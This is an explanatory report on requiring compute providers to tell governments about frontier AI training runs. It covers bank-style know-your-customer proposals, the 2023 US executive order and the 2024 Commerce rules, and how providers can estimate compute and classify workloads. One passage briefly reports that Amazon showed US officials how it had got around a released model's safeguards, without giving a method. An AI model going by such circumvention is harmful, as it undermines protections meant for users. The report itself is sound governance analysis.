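# Early government notice of frontier AI training through reports from compute providers

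## What is compute-provider reporting, and what is it meant to tell a government?

Compute-provider reporting is an arrangement in which organisations that supply large-scale computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence (AI) notify a government when someone uses, or is about to use, enough of it to train one of the most powerful models. A compute provider may rent its machines to outside customers or supply them to AI teams inside the same company. The developer is the organisation that designs and trains the model. A provider report lists whose computing job it is, how many chips it occupies and from what date, but contains little about the model. Supporters still want these reports because developers have to secure the hardware long before they have a model that anyone could test.

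At present, a government usually learns of a powerful model when its developer chooses to disclose it. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic withheld it from general release largely for that reason. Some government organisations tested the model before the announcement. Anthropic also briefed the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Commerce Department and senior federal officials beforehand, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. European institutions still had no access after four or five meetings with the company, according to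 The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

Anthropic also told the US government several times that it planned to release a successor, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In the preceding weeks, it worked with US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute on testing the model's safeguards. A few days before the release, President Trump signed an order allowing the federal government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before they go public. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary for developers. Officials got weeks of warning through self-disclosure, which means that the developer chose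 to hand over the information. The testing is pre-release access, which begins only when there is already a model to test.

### Why the supplier knows early

A language model is, underneath, a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Training sets them. Software feeds the model a piece of data, measures how far the model's output falls from the desired one, shifts the numbers slightly to shrink the error, and goes on to the next piece. Every step consists of multiplications and additions, and each of these single calculations is an operation (OP). The size of a training run is its total number of operations, while the speed of hardware is a number of operations per second, so that roughly

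total OP = number of chips × OP per second per chip × seconds of running × share of peak speed achieved.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that a data centre in Abilene, Texas, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10²¹ low-precision operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take just under six days. Real runs take longer because chips never sustain their peak speed and data centres also run other jobs.

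No single chip could finish such a job in a useful time, so developers divide it among thousands of specialised chips, known as AI accelerators. They link these into a cluster, a group of computers that work on one task and constantly exchange results. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. That is 54 to 60 million chip-hours. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company used more than 100,000 chips in one run for the first time for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026. Runs have also grown about 40% longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer that starts later with better chips and methods can still finish ahead.

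A frontier training run is one near or above the largest scale anyone has reached, and that scale is increasing quickly. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

Developers arrange purchases of computing on this scale directly with the provider. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gives the commercial reasons. Chips are scarce, so customers request them in advance. Developers want one large interconnected cluster and specify it in the order. A purchase worth tens of millions of dollars goes through a sales team, which will want to know that the customer can pay. Once the job is running, the provider bills by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into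 a number of operations.

Later events support them. Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (December 2024) announced a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips on which Anthropic would build its future models, with more than five times the computing power used for its models at the time. The cluster was in full operation within a year. At Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, land clearing began in May 2024 and Oracle started delivering racks in June 2025. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* states that the company trained GPT-5.5 there. In both cases the provider knew the customer and the rough scale of the hardware long before the model existed.

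A large order for computing is good evidence that a customer will be able to train a large model from a certain date, but much weaker evidence that a particular run has begun, because customers also use clusters for other work. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for research and development and the other half for inference, which means running finished models for users. In 2024, it used most of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs.

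### Kinds of compute provider

A few very large cloud and internet companies, the "hyperscalers", own most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave rent out AI chips and do little else. Some developers own their hardware or are part of a parent company that does.

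These groups overlap. Google trains its models on its own chips and also rents chips to Anthropic. SpaceX built data centres for its AI division and now leases some of their capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers each used in December 2025, converting different chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

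| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Where the hardware comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented almost entirely |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented almost entirely |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Mostly parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Own company |

By these median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 48% of the total. The estimates are uncertain (Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million), but if they are roughly right, a rule that covered only rentals to outside customers would leave out about half of the computing at the frontier.

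*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) would close that gap by counting a technology company that supplies its own compute as a compute provider, so it could not escape the rules by labelling its usage internal. Egan and Heim had been more tentative, calling in-house coverage possibly desirable and warning that it would probably need new legal authority. Even with that authority, the government would not get an independent account of in-house training. When Oracle reports on OpenAI, the information comes from a second company with its own records and legal exposure. Google would be reporting on itself if it reported on Google DeepMind, so the value of its report would depend on whether an agency could check it.

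### The comparison with banks

The idea of using providers as a source of information came from banking. Under US know-your-customer (KYC) rules, banks must identify each client and the people who own or control it, examine risky clients more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Microsoft suggested something similar for AI computing before Egan and Heim worked out a scheme in October 2023.

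Egan and Heim observed that the most capable models tend to come from the largest training runs. Most developers find it impractical to build their own data centres, so they rent computing from providers, which already have the usage figures. Yet US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim therefore proposed a reporting threshold, an amount of computing above which duties begin, initially set at about the level used for GPT-4. Customers above it would be identified by their company registration, directors and every beneficial owner, meaning anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. They would also give a general account of what the computing was for. Egan and Heim expected several benefits, including tighter export controls and officials who understand the industry better. On early notice, they claimed the scheme could warn of "sudden advancements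 in AI capabilities".

Under their scheme, providers report only customers that fit a "high-risk" profile. Most of the suggested criteria concern sanctions lists, links to countries of concern and unexplained funding, but one is a request for much more computing than developers typically use for current leading models. That criterion would catch a large jump in scale, but a well-known American developer training its next model with a typical amount of computing would pass the identity checks and generate no report. A government that wants to hear of every frontier run therefore needs a reporting duty based only on the size of the run. An earlier British submission, *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, came closer to that. It recommended that AI companies report training runs above a very high threshold and that providers also check their customers.

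Banking also shows how reporting rules can fail. Regulators barely enforced the US rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston prompted them to. Customers split cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim expect developers who want to avoid being reported to try something similar, by dividing one large job into several small ones or buying compute from several providers through shell companies.

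Compute-provider reporting differs from financial reporting in other ways, mostly in the scheme's favour. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022 because they screen enormous numbers of clients. Frontier training involves only a few companies, each making one or two frontier runs a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Unlike a cash deposit, which has a fixed amount on the day, a training run accumulates operations over months, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expect few borderline cases because customers tend to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

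The more important difference is that bank checks exist to find out who is behind an account, whereas officials already know who a developer like OpenAI is. A report on such a developer would add the scale and date of its training. Identity checks matter most when officials have never heard of the customer, or when the customer is a front for somebody else.

Later critics have mainly questioned whether oversight through compute providers can supervise how people use models. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that customer checks suit training, with its large identifiable customers and long jobs, far better than inference, where software sends vast numbers of small requests. It also relays an argument by Alexander that capable open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, have made control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. That is a serious problem for supervising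 use, but less of one for early notice, because somebody still has to train an open-weight frontier model on a large cluster before anyone can download it.

### Keeping a record and sending a report

Heim and colleagues set customer identification inside a wider account of what providers can do for a regulator, with four roles:

- Securing means protecting the data centre, its networks and the models inside from theft and attack.
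- Record keeping means collecting and retaining high-level information about customers and their usage.
- Verifying means actively checking claims: that customers are who they say they are, that the hardware is doing the kind of work they declared (workload classification), and that the number of operations matches (compute accounting).
- Enforcing means limiting or cutting off access. A provider could, for instance, withhold a cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government of its planned run.

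Heim and colleagues deliberately treat reporting as separate from these four. Record keeping is the easiest of the four because providers already hold much of the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this layer as partly in operation through providers' systems for billing, service optimisation and fraud detection. But a record can stay with the provider for years. Officials get it through a warrant or a formal request, typically after an incident, when they want to trace who trained a harmful model. They must already suspect something to ask for it, whereas with reporting the provider contacts the government first. Heim and colleagues think that in many cases the information should stay with the provider until the law requires its release, but that regulators might want providers to report a large training run unprompted. The US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since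 revoked, called for such reports on foreign customers.

Providers sometimes go to governments voluntarily. On 11 June 2026, two days after Fable 5 came out, Amazon, which rents computing to Anthropic, called administration officials to show them how it had got around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, and by the next evening a government directive had led Anthropic to switch off the model for all its customers. Amazon's information mattered, but it concerned a finished model already in public use.

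### Lead time, detail and coverage

The purpose considered here is for a government to know, before a model is released, who is training what, at what scale and when. Heim and colleagues' programme is broader. Three measures show how well a reporting rule serves this narrower purpose.

Lead time is the time between when the government learns of a training run and when the model is released. Six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its public announcement. A report from the compute provider at the start of training would have added the length of the training run to those six weeks, and a report when the hardware contract was signed would have come even earlier.

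Detail is how much an agency can learn from the report about the customer, the hardware, the dates and the work. More detail tends to mean less lead time. When the contract is signed, a provider knows the customer and the size of the cluster, but knows the purpose only from what the customer says. Near the end of a run, it can count the operations, but that count may overstate the compute used for training. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total usage, including trial versions, can be two to four times what the training itself consumed. The provider's billing data doesn't show what the model can do at any stage.

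Coverage is the share of frontier training runs that a rule would capture. If reports cover nearly every run, an agency that receives none for a quarter can conclude that nobody is training at the frontier, but it can conclude very little if they cover only half. Gaps arise when developers use in-house hardware or when customers spread their work over several providers or countries. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) identifies distributed training as a third reason for gaps. Developers still prefer to concentrate their chips in large clusters, but newer methods make it more feasible to train across many scattered sites, each possibly too small to trigger a report.

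## Has any government required compute providers to report AI training?

No government is known to have put into force a requirement that compute providers report AI training. The United States came closest. In October 2023, President Biden ordered reports from developers, owners of large clusters, and cloud companies with foreign customers. The Commerce Department drafted two rules in 2024 to carry out the order, and in the meantime it collected some information from developers. Both rules were still proposals when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no later law is known to have revived the reporting requirements for compute providers.

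### Three duties in one order

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set out the reporting duties. The first applied to any company that was building, or showed an intent to build, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The company had to tell the government about its current and planned training, its protection of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the results of its safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

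Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its existence, location and computing power. This rule covered compute providers only as holders of hardware, so they did not have to report who was renting it.

The remaining duty was the only one that concerned customers. Cloud companies would have to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

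Biden relied on two laws. For developers and clusters, he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and study American industry for national defence. For cloud companies, he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president power over dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Biden used the emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. This is why the cloud reports covered only foreign customers, and only models with some use in hacking.

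| Duty | Who reports | Legal power | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | Developers | Defense Production Act | Mandatory survey, then a proposed rule |
| Large clusters | Whoever acquires or holds them | Defense Production Act | Same proposed rule; the survey went only to developers |
| Foreign customers' training | US cloud companies | IEEPA | Proposed rule |

Even in full operation, the order would not have required providers to report American customers. If Anthropic had rented a cluster from Amazon for a frontier run, Anthropic would have reported the run and Amazon would have reported the cluster. Officials would have had to match the two reports themselves. Doing so would have helped them check whether the developer had access to enough hardware for the run it described, but would not have revealed a run the developer failed to report.

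The order also told Commerce to require the developer and cluster reports within 90 days, but only to propose regulations for cloud companies in that time. A proposed regulation has no force until the agency has taken public comments and issued a final version. Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 and published the cloud proposal three days later.

### The January 2024 proposal for cloud companies

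The cloud proposal is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Most of the document covers a rule that would have made cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers, under an order Trump signed in January 2021 to combat hacking. BIS added the reports on AI training to that older project.

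The duty to report applied to every US company that sells "infrastructure as a service", which means processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. This included US firms that resell another company's machines, but not the foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies. Several companies and groups had asked for that exclusion when Commerce first consulted on the identity checks in 2021, and BIS agreed.

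A provider had to file a report when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person, or on a foreign person's behalf, that resulted or *could result* in the training of a covered model. BIS gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a sufficiently large model on a US provider's machines. The provider must report it.
- A US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. It must report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model.
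- A US company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign customer, but changes during training give it reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions after all. The duty begins at that point.
- A US company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines housed in somebody else's building. The company doing the training reports, and the owner of the building does not.

The provider would then have had 15 calendar days to report, counted from the transaction or from when it learned of it. Signing the agreement counted as a transaction, so the deadline could have fallen before training began, and the report would have included the expected start and end dates. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that such a transaction had occurred, and officials could infer that awareness if a company had deliberately avoided finding out. A provider could not have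 escaped the duty simply by never asking what a very large order was for, though it might still have had difficulty judging an ambiguous one.

A foreign company that resold computing capacity from a US provider would have had 15 days to report a covered transaction to that provider, which would have had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If a foreign reseller broke the rules and didn't correct the violation, the US provider would have had to stop supplying it. This would have let Commerce use US providers to enforce rules on the customers of foreign firms over which it had no direct authority.

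The penalties were those set by IEEPA. A civil fine could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the limit would be twice the contract's value. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### The September 2024 proposal for developers and clusters

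The January survey gave Commerce only one set of answers, and it needed a standing rule to keep receiving information. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security published that rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

The rule applied to US citizens, residents and organisations, and to anyone located in the United States. They had to notify BIS if they were conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a cluster with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, or if they planned to do either within six months. This applied whether or not they owned the hardware, so a company like Google would have had to report its in-house training, which the cloud proposal did not cover.

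Notices were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A notice sent on 15 April, for example, had to cover everything planned up to 15 October. The notice only had to identify the activity. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. The company had 14 days to resubmit answers that BIS found incomplete and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. After its first notice, a company had to write in every quarter, even if it had nothing new to report. It could stop after seven quarters in a row without any reportable activity.

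For a compute provider, the practical duty was to disclose large clusters it was acquiring or planned to acquire. BIS listed four topics for its follow-up questions: training activities, control of the weights, safety tests and other risks to safety or security. The list did not include the identity of a cluster's tenants, although BIS could ask about other topics. Under the rule, officials could have learned of new capacity months in advance without learning who would use it.

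### What BIS expected compliance to cost

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It also estimated that reporting would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. With 15 respondents, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. Most of that time would presumably have been spent on the detailed questions, since the quarterly notice was only an email.

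The estimated ranges for the January proposal are far wider. BIS expected it to affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and to cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. For the lower number of firms, BIS counted a core group of cloud companies. For the upper number, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the census, though it noted that most of them probably did not resell cloud services.

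The AI reports account for little of either total. BIS estimated that handling reports on foreign customers' training, together with paperwork from foreign resellers, would cost $25,525 at the low end and $15.2 million at the high end. That is about 9% of the total in both cases, and between $4,084 and $11,000 a year for each firm involved. Each report on a training run would take 20 minutes on average. At the high end, 84% of the total cost comes from running and updating the identity checks, which would apply to every foreign account, however small.

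These figures are the agency's, and 20 minutes seems optimistic for a filing that must name the customer's ultimate owners and estimate the size of a training run, under threat of criminal penalties. BIS separately allowed for 20 to 40 hours of legal advice per firm each year, though. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be small compared with a contract for a frontier-scale cluster. A rule that required only the training reports would have cost much less than the one BIS proposed.

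### Objections to the cloud proposal

Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) reports that BIS received 522 submissions on the January proposal. An agency normally answers such comments when it issues the final rule, and BIS is not known to have issued one. The official replies on record are therefore to the 21 comments Commerce received in 2021, before the project covered AI training.

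Commenters in both rounds often complained about the burden. In 2021 most companies and groups warned that identity checks would be expensive. BIS responded by letting each provider design its own checks according to its risks, letting US resellers adopt a larger provider's programme, and offering exemptions to companies with good security practices. It also dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers. The exemptions covered only the identity checks, so an exempt provider would still have had to report AI training.

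The concessions did not satisfy the industry. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, wrote of "grave concerns" and "fatal flaws", and expected harm to a wide range of companies and to users' privacy. Part of the problem was the proposal's breadth. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, pointed out that its definition of cloud services included content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution. BIS had justified this breadth in the proposal by noting that foreign hackers can use many kinds of service to attack American targets. That is a reasonable argument where hacking is concerned, but it doesn't apply to frontier training, which can't be done on services such as domain name resolution.

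A second complaint was that the rule would not work. Some commenters in 2021 thought capable hackers would get around any identity check, and others thought foreign customers would move to foreign clouds if Commerce started restricting accounts. BIS promised to weigh the competitive harm to US providers before imposing such restrictions, but it had no real answer to the concern about evasion. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal of keeping malicious foreign actors off American clouds but judged the proposed methods ineffective.

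Feldgoise and Dohmen, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged the identity checks separately from the reports on AI training, which most of the debate did not do. They supported the checks as an important step despite their limits, but wanted BIS to delay the reports until it had persuaded allied countries to adopt matching rules. The case for waiting is fairly strong for foreign developers, because they can look for a provider that doesn't have to report them. It is weaker for American developers whose clusters are already in the United States, but the proposal did not cover them.

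NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, objected in principle. It warned that technical conditions and reports for large models could chill innovation, writing "We do not need an 'FDA for AI.'" The comparison goes too far. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it, whereas under the proposal a provider had to file a report but could keep serving the customer. Commerce could restrict foreign accounts under a separate part of the rule, but only after an investigation into malicious cyber activity. NetChoice's objection makes more sense as a prediction that notification would later lead to licensing.

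*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment on the September rule from the AI policy institute IAPS, asked BIS to supplement company reports with a voluntary channel for individual employees and outside parties. The channel would have given officials some means of catching false or missing reports, for which the proposal otherwise relied on BIS's own questioning.

### The dispute over legal authority

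The September rule relied on a power in the Defense Production Act to obtain information from "any person" when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The power expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS had long used it to survey particular industries on topics such as employment, supply chains and production.

The objection is that a standing reporting requirement for commercial AI differs from a survey, which describes an industry for a study that eventually ends. The September rule would have continued indefinitely and covered companies whether or not they sold anything to the military. On this view, the government was using a law about military supply to regulate software that Congress had never chosen to regulate.

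In the proposal itself, BIS replied that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive. It argued that the government therefore needs to know how many companies are developing such models or own the hardware to do so, in case it has to stimulate production, and whether the models are reliable and secure enough for military use. BIS added that the government must also prepare the defence industry for adversaries who use similar models to make weapons. It concluded that it needed an "ongoing assessment" because the technology changes so quickly.

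The argument is most convincing for hardware. Counting the firms that own enough computing power to build an advanced model is close to an ordinary survey of industrial capacity. Asking a company whether its model makes biological weapons easier to produce is less like one, and BIS needed the additional step about adversaries to justify it. So the part of the rule that mattered most to compute providers was probably also the easiest to defend. The Act's wording isn't limited to manufacturers or developers, so it might even have allowed BIS to ask providers about their American customers, but BIS never proposed doing so.

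IEEPA gave the cloud proposal a clearer legal basis but a narrower reach. Because the law addresses foreign threats, it suits reports on foreign customers but would be a poor basis for reports on OpenAI or Anthropic. To require US cloud companies to report every frontier training run, the government would need to rely on the Defense Production Act or ask Congress for a new statute. The revocation of the order left both questions unresolved.

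### After January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That ended the instruction for Commerce to collect the reports. The revocation left in place the two statutes and the 2021 order behind the identity checks, so the cloud proposal lost the legal basis only for its AI section.

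Neither proposal appears to have been finalized or formally withdrawn. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the January rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a text collected in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows nothing after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* also lists the September rule as proposed, but is based on a copy that predates the revocation.

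Commerce's later plans also show that reports on AI training are not among BIS's priorities. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the trade rules on Commerce's 2025 agenda does not list either proposal as pending, completed or withdrawn. Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year names three main projects for BIS: a new framework for AI exports, copper tariffs and looser export controls on drones. These lists do not prove that BIS has abandoned the rules, because an agency can return to a proposal after leaving it dormant for years.

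BIS stated in September 2024 that it had collected information through the January survey, which went to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models. It made allowances for companies that had already submitted complete answers. Some of the surveyed companies may also have been compute providers, but they answered as developers. Neither the quarterly notices nor the cloud companies' reports on foreign customers ever became compulsory. There is no public evidence that any provider ever filed a report on a customer's training run.

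The nearest thing to a successor was the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It limited how many advanced American chips most countries could import. Providers could obtain more chips abroad if they met security standards and accepted strict reporting rules, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule placed no general duty on providers to report training. The Department of Commerce has since stopped enforcing it and plans to rescind it formally. In March 2026 the department also withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

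Trump's order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, relies on voluntary cooperation. No known measure in Congress, the EU or elsewhere includes the duty that the January 2024 proposal would have placed on cloud companies. The EU's AI Act does impose duties on "providers" of general-purpose models, but it uses that term for the companies that develop the models and put them on the market, not the ones that rent them the computers.

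## What can a provider see of its customer's work?

A compute provider normally knows who its large customers are, which chips they have and for how long. It can also measure how heavily they use the chips, but it usually can't read their code or training data. So it can fairly easily work out the maximum computing a customer could have used to train a model. It is harder to establish that the customer trained a large model, especially now that developers use much of their training computing to generate text, which chips also do when serving users.

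The US proposal of January 2024 depended on providers making this judgement, because a cloud company could not have known from a customer's name alone whether it had to file a report.

### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues sorted the available data into five layers, drawing on privacy policies, other public information and conversations with providers. In the table, a node is a single computer, which may hold several AI chips.

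| Layer | Examples | Does the provider already collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment card, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
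| Chip and node | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code and data | Program, training data, training settings | No | The provider can't normally inspect it |

In six interviews, large and small providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already have cluster and chip data, because it helps them tune their services.

Billing data is the most useful for early notice. The provider allocates the chips, so a customer that lies about its name or plans still can't hide how many it has. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, so a customer that splits its work among several providers would look like several smaller customers.

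Customers can fake their identity more easily, but very few rent hardware on this scale, so a provider can examine each one closely. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers adopt the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners.

Providers promise to leave a customer's code and data alone, and generally look at them only with permission, to keep the cluster running, or when the law compels them. The code and data contain much of what a regulator might most like to know, including the model's design and its training data.

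### Counting the operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used or could have used. It uses the same formula that gives the size of any training run: chips × peak speed × utilisation × time. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the customer achieves. The provider gets the number of chips and the time from billing data and, in the simplest version, assumes values for peak speed and utilisation.

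Suppose that a customer rents Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days and achieves 34% utilisation. How many would it need to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order? With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the sum is:

- 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 7.776 million seconds
- 989 × 10¹² OP per second × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.61 × 10²¹ OP per chip
- 10²⁶ OP ÷ 2.61 × 10²¹ OP per chip ≈ 38,000 chips

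Heim and colleagues use the same duration and utilisation but get about 60,000 chips. They don't state a peak speed, though their answer implies one of about 630 trillion operations per second, a little under two-thirds of the figure above.

A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of its calculations. The figure of 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers, but an H100 can process less precise 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. A developer who trained entirely in 8-bit at the same utilisation would need only about 19,000 chips. These differences could determine whether a provider notices a customer. A provider that watched only for customers with 60,000 H100s would overlook one with 40,000, which could pass 10²⁶ operations in 86 days.

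The assumed utilisation has just as much effect. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, although training runs commonly reach about 50%. At 50%, the 16-bit calculation gives 26,000 chips.

A provider can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. AI chips have built-in counters that record how many instructions they execute, and a provider can also measure the data moving through a chip's memory or between nodes. Power is a rougher guide, because a busy chip draws much more than an idle one but its consumption doesn't rise in proportion to its work. Even an exact count of operations can exceed what the training strictly requires, because developers often make chips repeat a calculation to avoid storing the earlier result.

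The same arithmetic can test what a customer declares. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken and comparing that with the chip-hours used. For example, a customer might say that it used 40,000 H100s for 90 days to train one model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation, that training would take about 21 million chip-hours, but the provider has billed for 86 million. The other 65 million would be enough for a further 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The customer may have an innocent explanation, such as running experiments or a service for users, but the provider can ask what the extra chip-hours were for.

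Without a declaration, the total compute is only an upper limit on any one job. A customer could use a cluster of 38,000 H100s for the 90 days to train one model with 10²⁶ operations or ten models with 10²⁵ each, and the bill would be the same.

### Recognising a training run

To learn more than the upper limit, a provider can try to classify the customer's workload. For early notice, it mainly has to distinguish large-scale training from inference, and both from other work that runs on AI chips, such as scientific simulation.

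The size of an order alone is a strong clue that a customer is training a frontier model. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among the chips and little traffic to the internet.

Training produces distinctive traffic inside the cluster because chips that train a model together must keep combining their results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates this traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on groups of 128 chips. Each group had to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second to stay synchronized with the others. A group of the same size serving the model to users would take in only about 85 kilobytes of text per second, some 1.5 million times less. Scher and Thiergart think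 newer training methods could cut training traffic by a factor of 10,000, which would still leave it about 150 times higher than the traffic from serving users.

Heim and colleagues outline a process in four steps for making routine use of such clues:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. Providers tend to specialise, so the list may be short.
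2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and records the cluster and chip data. Providers with similar hardware could pool their records.
3. It sets technical thresholds that separate the kinds of job, or trains a machine-learning classifier to do so, and tests the result on the recorded data.
4. For each customer who has or wants one of these configurations, it verifies the customer's identity, asks what the hardware is for, and uses the classifier to check the answer. It investigates further where the result is uncertain.

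As evidence that classification can work, Heim and colleagues cite research with the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of technical records from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers built from it were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures, or basic model designs. A classifier could do this well and still be unable to tell whether a model was training or serving users, so the 95% is not an accuracy rate for detecting frontier training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites it as accuracy in "identifying AI training", which is a stronger claim than Heim and colleagues' description supports.

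Heim and colleagues have doubts about applying the result to commercial clusters. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than those of paying customers. They also used only a few kinds and sizes of hardware.

### Why a small error rate causes many false alarms

Even a 5% error rate may be too high, because frontier runs are so rare. If a provider handles 1,000 large jobs, five of which are frontier runs, and its classifier mislabels 5% of frontier runs and 5% of other jobs, then on average it will correctly flag 4.75 of the five frontier runs. It will also wrongly flag about 50 of the other 995 jobs, so only about one alert in eleven will be right.

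The provider can make its alerts much more reliable by examining fewer jobs. If its billing records show that only 20 of the 1,000 jobs have enough hardware for a frontier run, including the five real ones, the same classifier will produce 4.75 correct alerts and 0.75 false ones, so about six alerts in seven will be right. To be as reliable on all 1,000 jobs, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

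### Measurements from 2026

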